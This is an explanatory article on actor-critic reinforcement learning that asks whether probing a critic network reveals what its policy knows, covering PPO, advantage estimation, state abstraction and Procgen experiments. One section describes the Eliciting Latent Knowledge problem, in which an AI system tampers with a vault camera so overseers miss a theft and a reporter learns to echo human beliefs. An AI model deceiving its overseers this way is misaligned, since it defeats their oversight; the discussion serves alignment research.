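# Does the critic of an actor-critic agent know what its policy knows?

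## Policies, critics and the problem of reading what a model knows

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act in an environment. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. Actor-critic methods are a branch of reinforcement learning that trains two parts together: a policy (the actor), which maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Current AI writing also uses "critic" for a language model that comments on another model's answers, but the critic of an actor-critic agent outputs only a number.

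The critic's output interests people who want to find out what an agent knows, because it has a fixed meaning as a forecast of reward. A policy network turns a camera image into percentages such as "left 70%, right 30%", which don't show what information went into them. If the critic's forecast for the same kind of image drops sharply when a door opens, its network has evidently detected something about the door that bears on reward. But the policy chooses the agent's actions, and it may be a separate network with a different training objective and sometimes different inputs, so it may not have or use that information.

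### The actor-critic loop

At each moment $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the policy picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, and a reward $r_t$ follows. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. The return is the total reward from that moment to the end of the episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

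$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Three averages of the return do most of the work:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t=s],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a],\qquad A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

The state value $V$ is the expected return from a state if the agent follows the current policy. The action value $Q$ is the expected return if the agent first takes a given action and then follows the policy. The advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

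A Harvard course text, *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods*, works through these quantities on the cart-pole task, in which a cart on a track has to keep a pole upright. The policy receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays near the centre, for at most 500 steps. Without discounting, $V$ is the average number of further steps the pole will stay up, and the advantage of "push left" is the number of steps that a push to the left adds to or subtracts from that average.

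Training repeats a short cycle. The current policy runs for a while and produces a log of states, actions and rewards. From the log the algorithm computes an estimate $\hat A_t$ of the advantage of each action, and it then moves the policy's parameters in a direction that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write as

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big].$$

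The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the advantage makes actions that turned out better than average more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, takes several such steps on each batch of data. It clips the objective so that changing an action's probability beyond a set ratio (20% either way in their best-scoring setting) brings no further improvement in the objective. Clipping keeps training stable and leaves the critic's purpose unchanged.

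The algorithm uses the critic to compute $\hat A_t$. The policy could learn from raw returns alone, but they are very noisy. In the cart-pole example, a policy trained on the raw return of one episode at a time was still not good after 2,000 episodes. With 20 episodes per update, it came close to the maximum of 500 steps, and with a learned critic and 50 episodes per update, it improved steadily. The batch sizes differ, so these runs do not isolate the critic's contribution. The critic's estimate serves as a baseline that reduces noise. The algorithm subtracts it from the observed return, so the update depends on whether the return was higher or lower than expected.

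Subtracting a baseline is legitimate because it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. For any function $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

since the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1. The baseline that gives the least noise is a weighted average of the action values, which comes close to $V^\pi(s)$ when the size of the gradient varies little from action to action.

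This identity holds whether the baseline is perfect, poor or constant. If the critic serves only as a baseline for complete returns, a bad critic makes learning slower and noisier but does not push the policy in the wrong direction on average. A competent policy therefore does not prove that its critic was accurate, let alone that the critic's network represented the facts that made the policy competent.

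Most actor-critic methods lean on the critic harder than that. They bootstrap, which means that they use the critic's own estimate of a later state in place of the rewards that actually followed. The one-step version of the advantage estimate is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose the critic predicts that a tilted pole will stay up for 40 more steps. The policy pushes left and receives a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 30 more steps from the new state. Without discounting, $\delta_t=1+30-40=-9$, so the update makes that push less likely. If the estimate of 30 was wrong, the policy has learned something false about the push. PPO generally combines $\delta_t$ with its values at later steps, using generalized advantage estimation, $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$, only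 the one-step estimate remains. If $\lambda=1$ and the sum covers a complete episode, the intermediate values cancel to leave $G_t-V(s_t)$, and the critic again serves only as a baseline.

The critic itself learns by regression. Its loss in PPO is the squared error

$$L_t^{VF}=\big(V_\phi(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters and the target is either the observed return or a partly bootstrapped version of it, $\hat A_t$ plus the critic's previous estimate. The choice of squared error is what gives the output its meaning. With the observed return as the target, the expected loss in a state splits into two terms:

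$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi(s)-G_t)^2\mid s\big]=\big(V_\phi(s)-V^\pi(s)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(G_t\mid s).$$

No choice of $\phi$ affects the variance of the return, so the critic does best by outputting $V^\pi(s)$, the value of the state under the current policy. This value changes as the policy changes during training, and the regression only fits the critic to it in states that the policy visits.

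The policy receives only one number per action from the critic, the advantage estimate, and only during training. It does not receive the critic's activations (the numbers that a network computes internally on the way to its output). The critic can influence the policy in one other way, if the two share a trunk, a set of common layers with a separate output head for each. A single combined objective, which includes the critic's loss, then shapes those layers. Schulman and colleagues allowed for this design but used networks with no shared parameters in their simulated robotics experiments.

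PPO is also used to train language models, where an episode is usually one answer and an action is one token (a word or piece of a word). *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO in this setting as also using a learned value function to estimate advantages. Some newer methods, such as GRPO, don't use a critic.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A trained model may hold and use information without reporting it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of getting such a model to report what it knows. The problem is now known by the paper's title, usually shortened to ELK, and belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.

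Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with sensors and actuators too complicated for its owners to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge whether samples of predicted footage look good, and another model learns to reproduce their judgements. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage gets the best score from that model.

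Some action sequences swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage looks perfect, so the people watching it don't know that the diamond is gone. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, and in that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

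The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output head on the predictor's computation that is trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training data has to come from situations that people understand well enough to answer reliably. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well on this data.

One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms. For instance, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The other is the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and the actions, and gives that as the answer. The two give the same answer in every case that people understand,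 so they have the same training loss. But when the camera has a fake image in front of it, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the training labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and therefore fits the data better.

Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might favour the direct translator, such as one on the reporter's computation time and another on its reliance on the last stages of the prediction. For each, they describe a case in which training could still favour the human simulator. Their standard is very high, because they want a method that works whatever the predictor's internal structure, and they regard several of the penalties as promising in less extreme cases.

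The SmartVault has a predictor and a search procedure, but no policy or critic. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses this arrangement for simplicity, and notes in footnote 5 that a more interesting system might train a value function, a policy or both to guide its search. Each would be another learned model, and "in practice we would care about ELK for each of them". Footnote 65 explains that the 
report focuses on a predictor because it is the cleanest case. The problem statement applies almost word for word to model-free agents, which learn how to act directly from reward without a model that predicts what they will observe, and to any other system trained by gradient descent that has picked up knowledge which lowers its loss.

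The actor-critic agent described above is one such model-free agent, and it contains two of the learned models that footnote 5 mentions. The footnotes imply that one should ask what the policy knows and also what the critic knows, but they do not say whether an answer for the critic would also answer the question for the policy. Christiano and colleagues expected these complications to leave the basic picture unchanged. That is reasonable if the aim is a general method that one could apply to each model in turn, but less obviously so if one hopes to examine only the critic because it is easier to read.

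### Two grades of knowing

The word "knows" needs a clearer meaning before it can apply to either network. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition, but they list informal signs that, taken together, would make it hard to deny that a model knew some fact about the world. The most useful sign here is that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact, and that this correlation is "causally responsible for M achieving a lower loss", where M is the model.

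That sign combines a correlation with a causal role. The two do not always occur together, so it helps to treat them as two grades of knowing.

The weaker grade is that the fact is decodable, which means that a probe predicts it correctly on inputs outside the probe's training set. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from another network's activations.

The stronger grade of knowledge requires the network to use the fact to produce its output. If someone altered the activations that carry the fact so that they represented something different, the output would change to match. This criterion is slightly weaker than the one in the ELK report because it also includes cases where using the fact raises the network's loss.

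Decodability alone is weak evidence that a network knows something. Suppose a cart-pole network has a first layer of 64 units with random weights and has not been trained. The layer mixes the four input numbers in 64 different ways, and a linear probe could recover the cart's position from the mixture almost perfectly, because the position was in the input and the layer has not discarded it. Nobody would say that this network knows where the cart is in any sense that matters for its behaviour.

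The probe can also mislead. If it is large enough, it may work out the fact itself from raw information in the activations, so its success is weak evidence that the network computed the fact. The ELK report raises a version of this worry about interpretability research, the study of networks' internal workings. It argues that when a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, a reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers are looking for. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the fact in a form that a simple probe misses.

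Using a fact always means using it for a particular output. A critic uses a fact when the fact affects its forecast of reward, and a policy uses it when the fact affects the probabilities of actions. Saying that "the agent" uses a fact doesn't distinguish between these uses.

### Three claims about one fact

For any given fact, say that someone has tampered with a camera, the question of whether the critic knows what the policy knows therefore breaks up into three claims:

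- The critic encodes the fact: a probe can decode it from the critic's activations.
- The policy encodes the fact: a probe can decode it from the policy's activations.
- The policy's choice depends on the fact: altering the activations that carry it changes the probabilities of the actions.

If the policy's choice depends on the fact, the policy's activations must encode it in some form, though a simple probe might not find it. None of the other inferences is reliable. For example, a policy can encode a fact that doesn't affect what it does, as the untrained network shows.

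It is no safer to infer what the policy knows from what the critic knows. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which the critic's representation is ideal for predicting value but lacks the information needed to pick the best action. A policy with only this representation could do no better than repeat the one action that keeps the episode from ending early. The example shows that a good critic need not contain everything a good policy needs, but it doesn't show how often trained networks come close to this case.

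If the policy and critic are separate networks, finding a fact in the critic doesn't establish that the policy represents the fact or uses it. If they share a trunk, a fact that a probe decodes from the shared layers is necessarily present in the policy's computation, but the policy's output head may not use it.

Agreement between probes on two separate networks can also be misleading. If both networks receive the same image and it plainly shows the fact, probes will probably decode the fact from both, just as they would from two untrained networks. Agreement is informative when a network has to work the fact out, as with tampering that no single image reveals. For such a fact, a successful probe on the critic supports a claim about the policy only if there is some reason to think that training pushed both networks to work out the same thing.

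## What each part needs to know to do its job

Whether training pushes the policy and the critic to work out the same facts depends on their objectives. The policy's job is to earn the highest expected return, and the critic's is to reach the lowest prediction error. Here, a network "needs" a fact if it can't do its job as well as possible while treating situations that differ in that fact as the same. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* applies much the same standard when it defines an optimal representation as one that allows the lowest achievable loss with the fewest distinct internal states.

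### A cue, a turn and a payment

In a simple example, an agent at the end of a corridor has to turn left or right. A sign on the wall, the cue, points left or right with equal probability. Turning the way it points gives a reward of 1, turning the other way gives 0, and the episode ends there. The policy and the critic are separate networks, and both receive the sign as input.

The policy needs the cue, a sign that carries the one bit of information its choice depends on. If it ignores the sign, it is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average. If it follows the sign, it earns 1.

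A critic that estimates V does not need that bit once training has finished. The trained policy turns the correct way after either cue, so V is 1 in both cases, and a critic that always outputs 1 makes no errors.

Suppose the correct turn pays 1 on some days and 10 on others, equally often, and a number on the wall shows which. V is then 1 or 10, depending on the day. A critic that ignored the number would do best to predict 5.5, and it would be off by 4.5 every time. The policy can ignore the number because the payoff doesn't affect which turn is correct. So each network needs one bit, and the two bits are unrelated.

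The theoretical example in *Studying the Interplay* has the same structure. Its agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To choose well, the policy only needs information about whether the current part is defective. The value also depends on how many parts remain, since each is another chance to earn reward. Many tasks of limited length have a similar fact that affects the remaining reward but not the best next action.

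### Partway through training

V is the value under the current policy, so what the critic needs to know changes as the policy learns. An untrained policy turns at random, so V is 0.5 after each cue, and the critic doesn't need to know the cue at this stage either.

In between, the policy may learn one cue faster than the other. If the correct turn again always earns a reward of 1, and the policy turns correctly 90% of the time when the sign points left and 60% of the time when it points right, then V is 0.9 after the left cue and 0.6 after the right. A critic that ignores the cue does best by predicting 0.75, which adds $0.15^2=0.0225$ to its average squared error. The randomness of the outcomes adds another 0.165 that no critic can remove, so using the cue reduces the total from 0.1875 to 0.165, or by 12%. Once the success rates reach 99% and 97%, ignoring the cue adds only 0.0001 to the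 error.

Learning the cue therefore lowers the critic's error a little for a while, and later hardly at all. But the squared-error loss doesn't remove a feature that has stopped being useful. The critic's output has to become the same for both cues, and its last layer can achieve this by giving the feature no weight while the earlier layers still compute it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, might slowly remove the feature. If the feature remains, a probe on the trained critic could still decode the cue.

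For this reason, a network may represent facts it doesn't need. A cue can also survive in the critic just because it was in the input and no layer discarded it, as in the untrained network described earlier. Analyzing what each part needs predicts which facts training will push a network to extract when extraction takes work, but it can't show that a fact is absent.

The policy's choices can also depend on the payment for part of training, even though the best policy does not use it. A correct turn produces a much larger advantage on a day that pays 10 than on a day that pays 1, so a policy that observes the payment may improve faster on the high-paying days and catch up on the others later.

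### Critics that score actions

A critic that estimates Q takes both the state and the action as inputs. When the sign points left, Q is 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and the values swap when it points right. Because the episode ends after the turn, these values are the same for every policy, so an exact Q critic needs the cue throughout training.

A Q critic also needs the payment, and some facts that neither the policy nor a V critic can use. Suppose a wrong turn carries a fine that is small on some days and large on others. The trained policy never pays it, so the size of the fine doesn't affect V or which turn is correct, but it does change Q for the wrong turn.

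| Fact | Does the best policy need it? | Does V under that policy depend on it? | Does Q depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way the sign points | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payment for the correct turn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for the wrong turn | No | No | Yes |

The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q, so an exact Q critic contains everything needed to choose it. This makes a Q critic a much better starting point for a probe than a V critic, but there are two complications.

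The critic only has to be right on its training data. If every turn in the data is correct, a critic that always outputs 1 fits perfectly without using the cue. If 5% of the turns are wrong, a critic that is given the turn but not the cue has an average squared error of about 0.0475, and one that also uses the cue can reduce this to zero. Mistakes in the data therefore push a Q critic to represent the cue. Methods that learn from stored experience can keep training on their early mistakes until those are removed from the store.

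A policy can also depend on facts it doesn't need. If both turns gave the same reward, the policy might come to turn left whenever the wall is green. The colour would then affect the policy's choice, but a critic of either kind could be exact without using it.

### When the reward comes late

In the example so far, the agent gets the reward immediately after the turn. Suppose instead that it has to walk down the side corridor it chose and gets the reward at the end, $k$ steps after the turn. It can still see the sign and which corridor it is in. There is no discounting, and the policy still turns at random, so V before the turn is 0.5.

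If training uses complete returns, the policy can learn even when the critic's output doesn't depend on the state. For example, if the critic outputs 0.5 at every step, a correct turn has an advantage of $1-0.5=0.5$ and a wrong turn has an advantage of $0-0.5=-0.5$, so training still favors the correct turn.

With one-step bootstrapping, the same critic prevents the policy from learning which way to turn. The turn itself brings no reward, so its advantage estimate is $\delta_t=0+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=0.5-0.5=0$ whichever way the agent turned. For the policy to learn, V must be higher after a correct turn than after a wrong one. If the critic outputs 1 after a correct turn and 0 after a wrong one, then $\delta_t$ is 0.5 or $-0.5$, and the policy gets the correct signal at once.

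Generalised advantage estimation covers the range between these cases through the parameter $\lambda$. For the critic that always outputs 0.5, every $\delta$ is zero except the last, when the payment $r$ arrives. The estimate for the turn is then

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^k\,(r-0.5).$$

For the critic that recognises right turns, the estimate is $\pm0.5$ at every $\lambda$, so $\lambda^k$ is the share of the signal that reaches the turn without the critic's help. At $\lambda=0.95$, a common setting, that share is 60% for a delay of 10 steps, 8% for 50 steps and 0.6% for 100 steps. The weakened signal still has the right sign, but in a longer task the noise from everything else that happens can obscure it.

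Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that in general a $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias to the discounted policy gradient only when V is inaccurate. They also describe the critic's contribution as reward shaping, which means adding $\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ to each reward. In the corridor, a good critic in effect moves the reward from the end of the walk to the turn. In their experiments the best $\lambda$ was well below the best discount factor $\gamma$, which they think is likely because lowering $\lambda$ adds far less bias than lowering $\gamma$ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

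This lets us use the policy's success to infer what the critic learned. If a policy learned the turn with a long delay and a low $\lambda$, the critic must have distinguished right turns from wrong ones at some point in training. With a delay of 5 steps and $\lambda=0.95$, the inference fails because 77% of the signal would have arrived even if the critic could not distinguish them.

In this case, V is still the same for both cues before the turn. After the turn, the critic has to represent whether the corridor matches the sign, which can't be determined from either one alone. This is narrower than representing the cue, so a probe for the sign's direction could fail on a critic whose later layers keep only the match. If the agent can see a coin at the end of the correct corridor, the critic can predict the reward from the coin without using the sign, and the policy will still learn to follow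 the sign. Bootstrapping only requires the critic to recognise how an action has turned out, from whatever evidence is available, rather than to know beforehand which action is right.

However, one network normally computes V at every step. If it learns to use the sign to estimate V after the turn, the same layers will probably also respond to the sign before the turn, when the sign isn't needed to compute V.

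### Which situations an agent can treat as the same

The corridor is a small case of a problem that researchers studied long before neural networks dominated the field. A state abstraction merges some states of an environment into one, and the problem is which mergers do no harm. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ordered abstractions by what they preserve. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the five levels, which run from the finest to the coarsest:

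- The model: two states merge only if every action brings the same reward and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities.
- The action values under every policy.
- The action values under the optimal policy.
- The best action together with its value.
- The best action alone.

Each item determines the ones below it, so an abstraction further down the list can merge at least as many states as one above it. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes that the finest level is also called bisimulation.

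Walsh and colleagues illustrate three of the levels with a grid world that has four variables: the agent's X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can raise the colour, for a penalty of 1 plus the current colour number, or raise the counter, for a penalty that is always 1. An abstraction that keeps only the best action needs just X. One that also keeps the value of the best action needs X and Y, and one that keeps all the optimal action values needs X, Y and the colour. Y is like the payment in the corridor, because it affects how much reward the agent will get but not what it should do. The colour is like the fine, because it determines the penalty for an action that a good agent avoids.

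V alone isn't one of the five levels, and it doesn't fit into their order. It is coarser than "the best action together with its value", but it can't be ranked against "the best action alone" because neither determines the other. In the corridor, an abstraction that keeps only V merges the two directions of the sign, and one that keeps only the best action merges the two payments.

Walsh and colleagues restate theorems that show why a learner of values needs more information than a policy does. If someone plans in the merged environment with a standard algorithm and applies the resulting policy to the real one, that policy is optimal with any of the first four abstractions. With the last, which keeps only the best action, it can be suboptimal. Q-learning, which learns action values from experience and chooses the action with the highest value, can fail in the same way, although Walsh and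 colleagues note that methods that search directly for a policy may still work.

A small extension of the corridor shows how the failure happens. Suppose the agent sees whether the day's payment is 1 or 10, then decides whether to pay an entry fee of 5. Once it is inside, the payment doesn't affect which way it should turn, so the coarsest abstraction merges the two kinds of day there. The merged state is worth 5.5 on average, so entering looks profitable every day, and on low-paying days the agent spends 5 to earn 1. The entry decision depends on the value of being inside, which can't be estimated accurately without knowing the payment.

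Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, put the distinction into the language of information theory. They study agents that learn from a fixed dataset to reach whatever goal they receive, and that see the goal only through a compressed encoding $Z$. With $S$ for the state, $G$ for the goal, $A$ for the optimal action and $V$ for the optimal value, they define

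$$\text{action-sufficient: } I(A;G\mid S,Z)=0,\qquad \text{value-sufficient: } I(V;G\mid S,Z)=0.$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information. The first condition means that, given the state and the encoding, the full goal provides no more information about the best action. The second means the same for the value.

Value sufficiency doesn't imply action sufficiency. Hyeon and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves up or down the whole numbers one step at a time and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The value depends only on the distance to the goal, so an encoding that keeps $|s-g|$ is enough to predict it exactly. But goals one step above and one step below the agent have the same encoding and require opposite moves. Hyeon and colleagues also prove that a policy's expected divergence from the optimal one is the sum of a modelling error, which training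 can reduce, and the term $I(A;G\mid S,Z)$, which it can't. The second term is one bit for a policy that receives no cue in the corridor.

Hyeon and colleagues developed these definitions to explain an experimental result. They trained two low-level policies on cube-manipulation tasks from the OGBench benchmark. One received a goal encoding learned by training a value function, and the other learned its own encoding while learning to choose actions. The policy with the value-based encoding succeeded much less often. Poor planning couldn't explain the difference, because both policies got correct intermediate goals. The value function was also sound by their measure, since its estimates usually rose along the path to the goal.

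The experiment is good evidence that features trained for value can lack information a policy needs, even when the value estimates are reliable. But it tested a compressed encoding. A critic with wide layers and no bottleneck has less need to discard direction, and the experiment doesn't show that it would.

All of these definitions also require exact matches, but real situations are hardly ever identical in value or anything else. For that reason, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) study approximate versions in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. What a trained network "needs" is likewise a matter of degree, as the shrinking penalty for ignoring the cue showed.

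### How much of Q the policy gradient uses

An exact Q critic needs more than the policy does, so one can ask how much of Q the policy's update actually depends on. Two papers from 1999 independently gave nearly the same answer. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, start from the exact gradient of the expected return $J$:

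$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\psi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a),\qquad \psi(s,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$. The vector $\psi$ has one component for each parameter of the policy.

Q can be written as a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, and so can each component of $\psi$. For each component, the formula multiplies its list by Q entry by entry, weights each product by how often the pair occurs, and adds up the results. Any part of Q that is at right angles to all the components contributes nothing to these sums, so the gradient depends on Q only through its projection onto the space that the components of $\psi$ span.

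The compatible-features theorem applies to a critic $f_w(s,a)=w^\top\psi(s,a)$, a weighted sum of the policy's own gradient features, with $w$ fitted to Q by least squares. The error left by the fit is orthogonal to every feature, so replacing Q with $f_w$ keeps the policy gradient exact, even if $f_w$ is a poor approximation of Q overall. Sutton and colleagues write that the critic must get "the relative value of the actions correct in each state". It doesn't have to get the absolute value of a state right, or the difference in value between states.

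Suppose the policy in the corridor has two parameters, one for the log-odds of turning left after each cue, and the payment varies between 1 and 10. After a left-pointing cue, the true gap in Q between the two turns is 1 on some days and 10 on others. The least-squares critic estimates a gap of 5.5 every day, because its features don't vary with the payment. After a right-pointing cue, it estimates a gap of 5.5 in the opposite direction. The critic is wrong about Q every day, but the gradient it gives is exactly right. The critic and the policy both need to represent the cue, but they can ignore the payment.

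If the policy had separate parameters for high-paying and low-paying days, the features would vary with the payment, and the critic would need to know the payment. Under the theorem, the critic therefore needs to know whatever the policy's parameters let it respond to, which may include facts that the best policy doesn't use.

Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, describe the result as a projection and conclude that the actor and critic should not be designed independently. They still let the critic have more features than the minimum the theorem requires, for practical reasons. Some of the policy's features can come close to zero or nearly duplicate one another, which makes the projection unstable. This happens in the corridor as the policy becomes nearly perfect, because $\psi$ goes to zero on the turns the policy makes. Extra features can also reduce the error when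 the critic bootstraps.

The theorem applies narrowly in current practice. Its critic is linear in features that change with every policy update, and Sutton and colleagues report a suggestion from Tsitsiklis that this linear form may be the only one that qualifies. PPO's critic is a general neural network that estimates V. As a function of state and action, V is the same for all actions, so it is orthogonal to every component of $\psi$, which restates the earlier baseline identity. A V critic can influence the expected gradient only by bootstrapping, where $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ replaces Q and so brings the critic's estimate of the next state's value into the update.

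### Critics whose gradient trains the policy

In PPO, the rewards enter the policy's update directly, and the critic adjusts them. Other methods, including deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC), train the policy entirely through the critic. The robotics paper *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) explains that most of the leading methods that learn from stored experience use a Q critic. Entering the policy's own action into this critic gives V.

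DDPG's policy outputs a single action $\mu_\theta(s)$ from a continuous range, such as a steering angle. Training asks how the critic's output would change if the action changed slightly, and moves the policy's parameters accordingly:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q_\phi(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\big].$$

*Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) calls this the action-gradient pathway. SAC's policy samples its actions, but SAC writes each one as a function of the policy's output and independent noise, so the critic's gradient can pass through the action in the same way. SAC also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

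To see what this requires of the critic, suppose the agent in the corridor chooses an angle $a$ between $-1$ (fully left) and $+1$ (fully right). Let $c=-1$ or $c=+1$ be the direction the sign points, and let the reward be $1-(a-c)^2/4$. A full turn the correct way still earns 1, and a full turn the wrong way still earns 0. The slope of Q with respect to $a$ is $(c-a)/2$, so an agent heading straight on, at $a=0$, gets a push of 0.5 in the direction the sign points.

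If the policy receives the cue but the critic does not, and the stored actions are unrelated to the cue, the critic learns the average over both signs, which has a slope of $-a/2$. That slope pushes every action towards zero, so the policy learns to walk straight ahead and collect 0.75, even though it receives the sign. Under PPO with complete returns, a policy trained with a critic without the cue would have learned to follow the sign.

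The two networks in DDPG and SAC are therefore linked. If a policy started from random weights, was trained only by the critic, and learned to respond correctly to some fact, then the slope of the critic's output must have varied with that fact or with something that accompanied it in the training data. If thorough probing throughout training found no trace of either in the critic, that would be good evidence that the policy hadn't learned to use the fact. The same result for a PPO critic with $\lambda=1$ would be very weak evidence.

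Even here, finding a fact in the critic is weaker evidence that the policy knows it. On days that pay 10, the slope is ten times as steep as on days that pay 1, so the critic has to represent the payment. The policy can ignore it because the best angle is the same. The policy learns from the critic's slopes near the actions it takes, so a critic whose values are all too high by the same amount trains it just as well as an accurate one.

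The two networks may also rely on different evidence for the same fact. Suppose a tone always comes from the side the sign points to. The critic could learn to use the tone while the policy learns to use the sign, and training would go smoothly because the tone and the sign always agree. If someone later reversed the sign but not the tone, the policy would follow the sign while the critic still rated the turn toward the tone highly.

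## What experiments find in separate and shared networks

Most of the evidence about what trained policies and critics represent comes from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 simple video games. A program generates each level from a random seed, so layouts, colours and backgrounds vary while the aim of the game stays the same. The agent sees a small colour image and chooses among 15 actions. Researchers usually train it on 200 levels and then test it on new ones to see whether a network has learned facts about the game or only about the training levels.

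### Phasic policy gradient and value distillation

The experiments grew out of the practical question of whether the policy and the critic should share a trunk. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) explains that in a shared trunk, features learned through one objective can help with the other, but training on one can also interfere with the other because both change the same parameters. Sharing also more or less forces both parts to make the same number of passes over each batch of data, although the critic often tolerates many more passes than the policy.

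Separate networks avoid both problems, but Cobbe and colleagues found that PPO with separate networks did badly on Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that it made no visible progress on many of the games. They think the policy's gradient is too sparse and noisy to train a network to interpret raw pixels, while the value error gives a denser signal. Cobbe and colleagues also suspect that image inputs cause the difficulty, since agents that receive a short list of numbers often do well with separate networks.

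Phasic policy gradient (PPG), the method that Cobbe and colleagues propose, keeps two networks but gives the policy network an extra output head that predicts value. The two networks train separately with the usual PPO losses for 32 rounds. An auxiliary phase then trains the policy network on all the data from those rounds to minimise

$$L^{joint}=\tfrac12\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t)-\hat V_t^{\text{targ}})^2\big]+\beta\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\big].$$

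The first term trains the policy's layers to compute features that predict value. The second penalises changes to the action probabilities, so the policy behaves much as before while its features change.

In PPG, the extra head learns from the same targets as the critic, and the critic's activations never enter the policy network. Researchers call this step value distillation, although the head doesn't copy the critic. *DNA* (2022) describes a related method in which the policy network learns to match the critic's output, which is only one number per state.

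PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO on nearly every game. More passes in the auxiliary phase helped, up to about six, but running that phase too often hurt. The extra training also makes the critic more accurate, but Cobbe and colleagues judge that sharing features matters more on Procgen. A single-network version that blocked the critic's gradient from the trunk except during the auxiliary phase did almost as well. So features that predict value seem to help a policy learn from images, at least if the value training doesn't constantly disturb the policy. These experiments measured learning speed, so they don't show whether the trained policy's choices depend on value.

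### When value features hurt

Raileanu and Fergus found a drawback to the same features. They compare two levels of the Procgen game Ninja whose opening screens differ only in background and wall colours. The best action on both screens is to move right. A standard PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the only reward is 10 points at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.999, which Cobbe and colleagues used, the opening screens are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. A critic has to tell the levels apart to predict that difference, and it can do so from the background colour.

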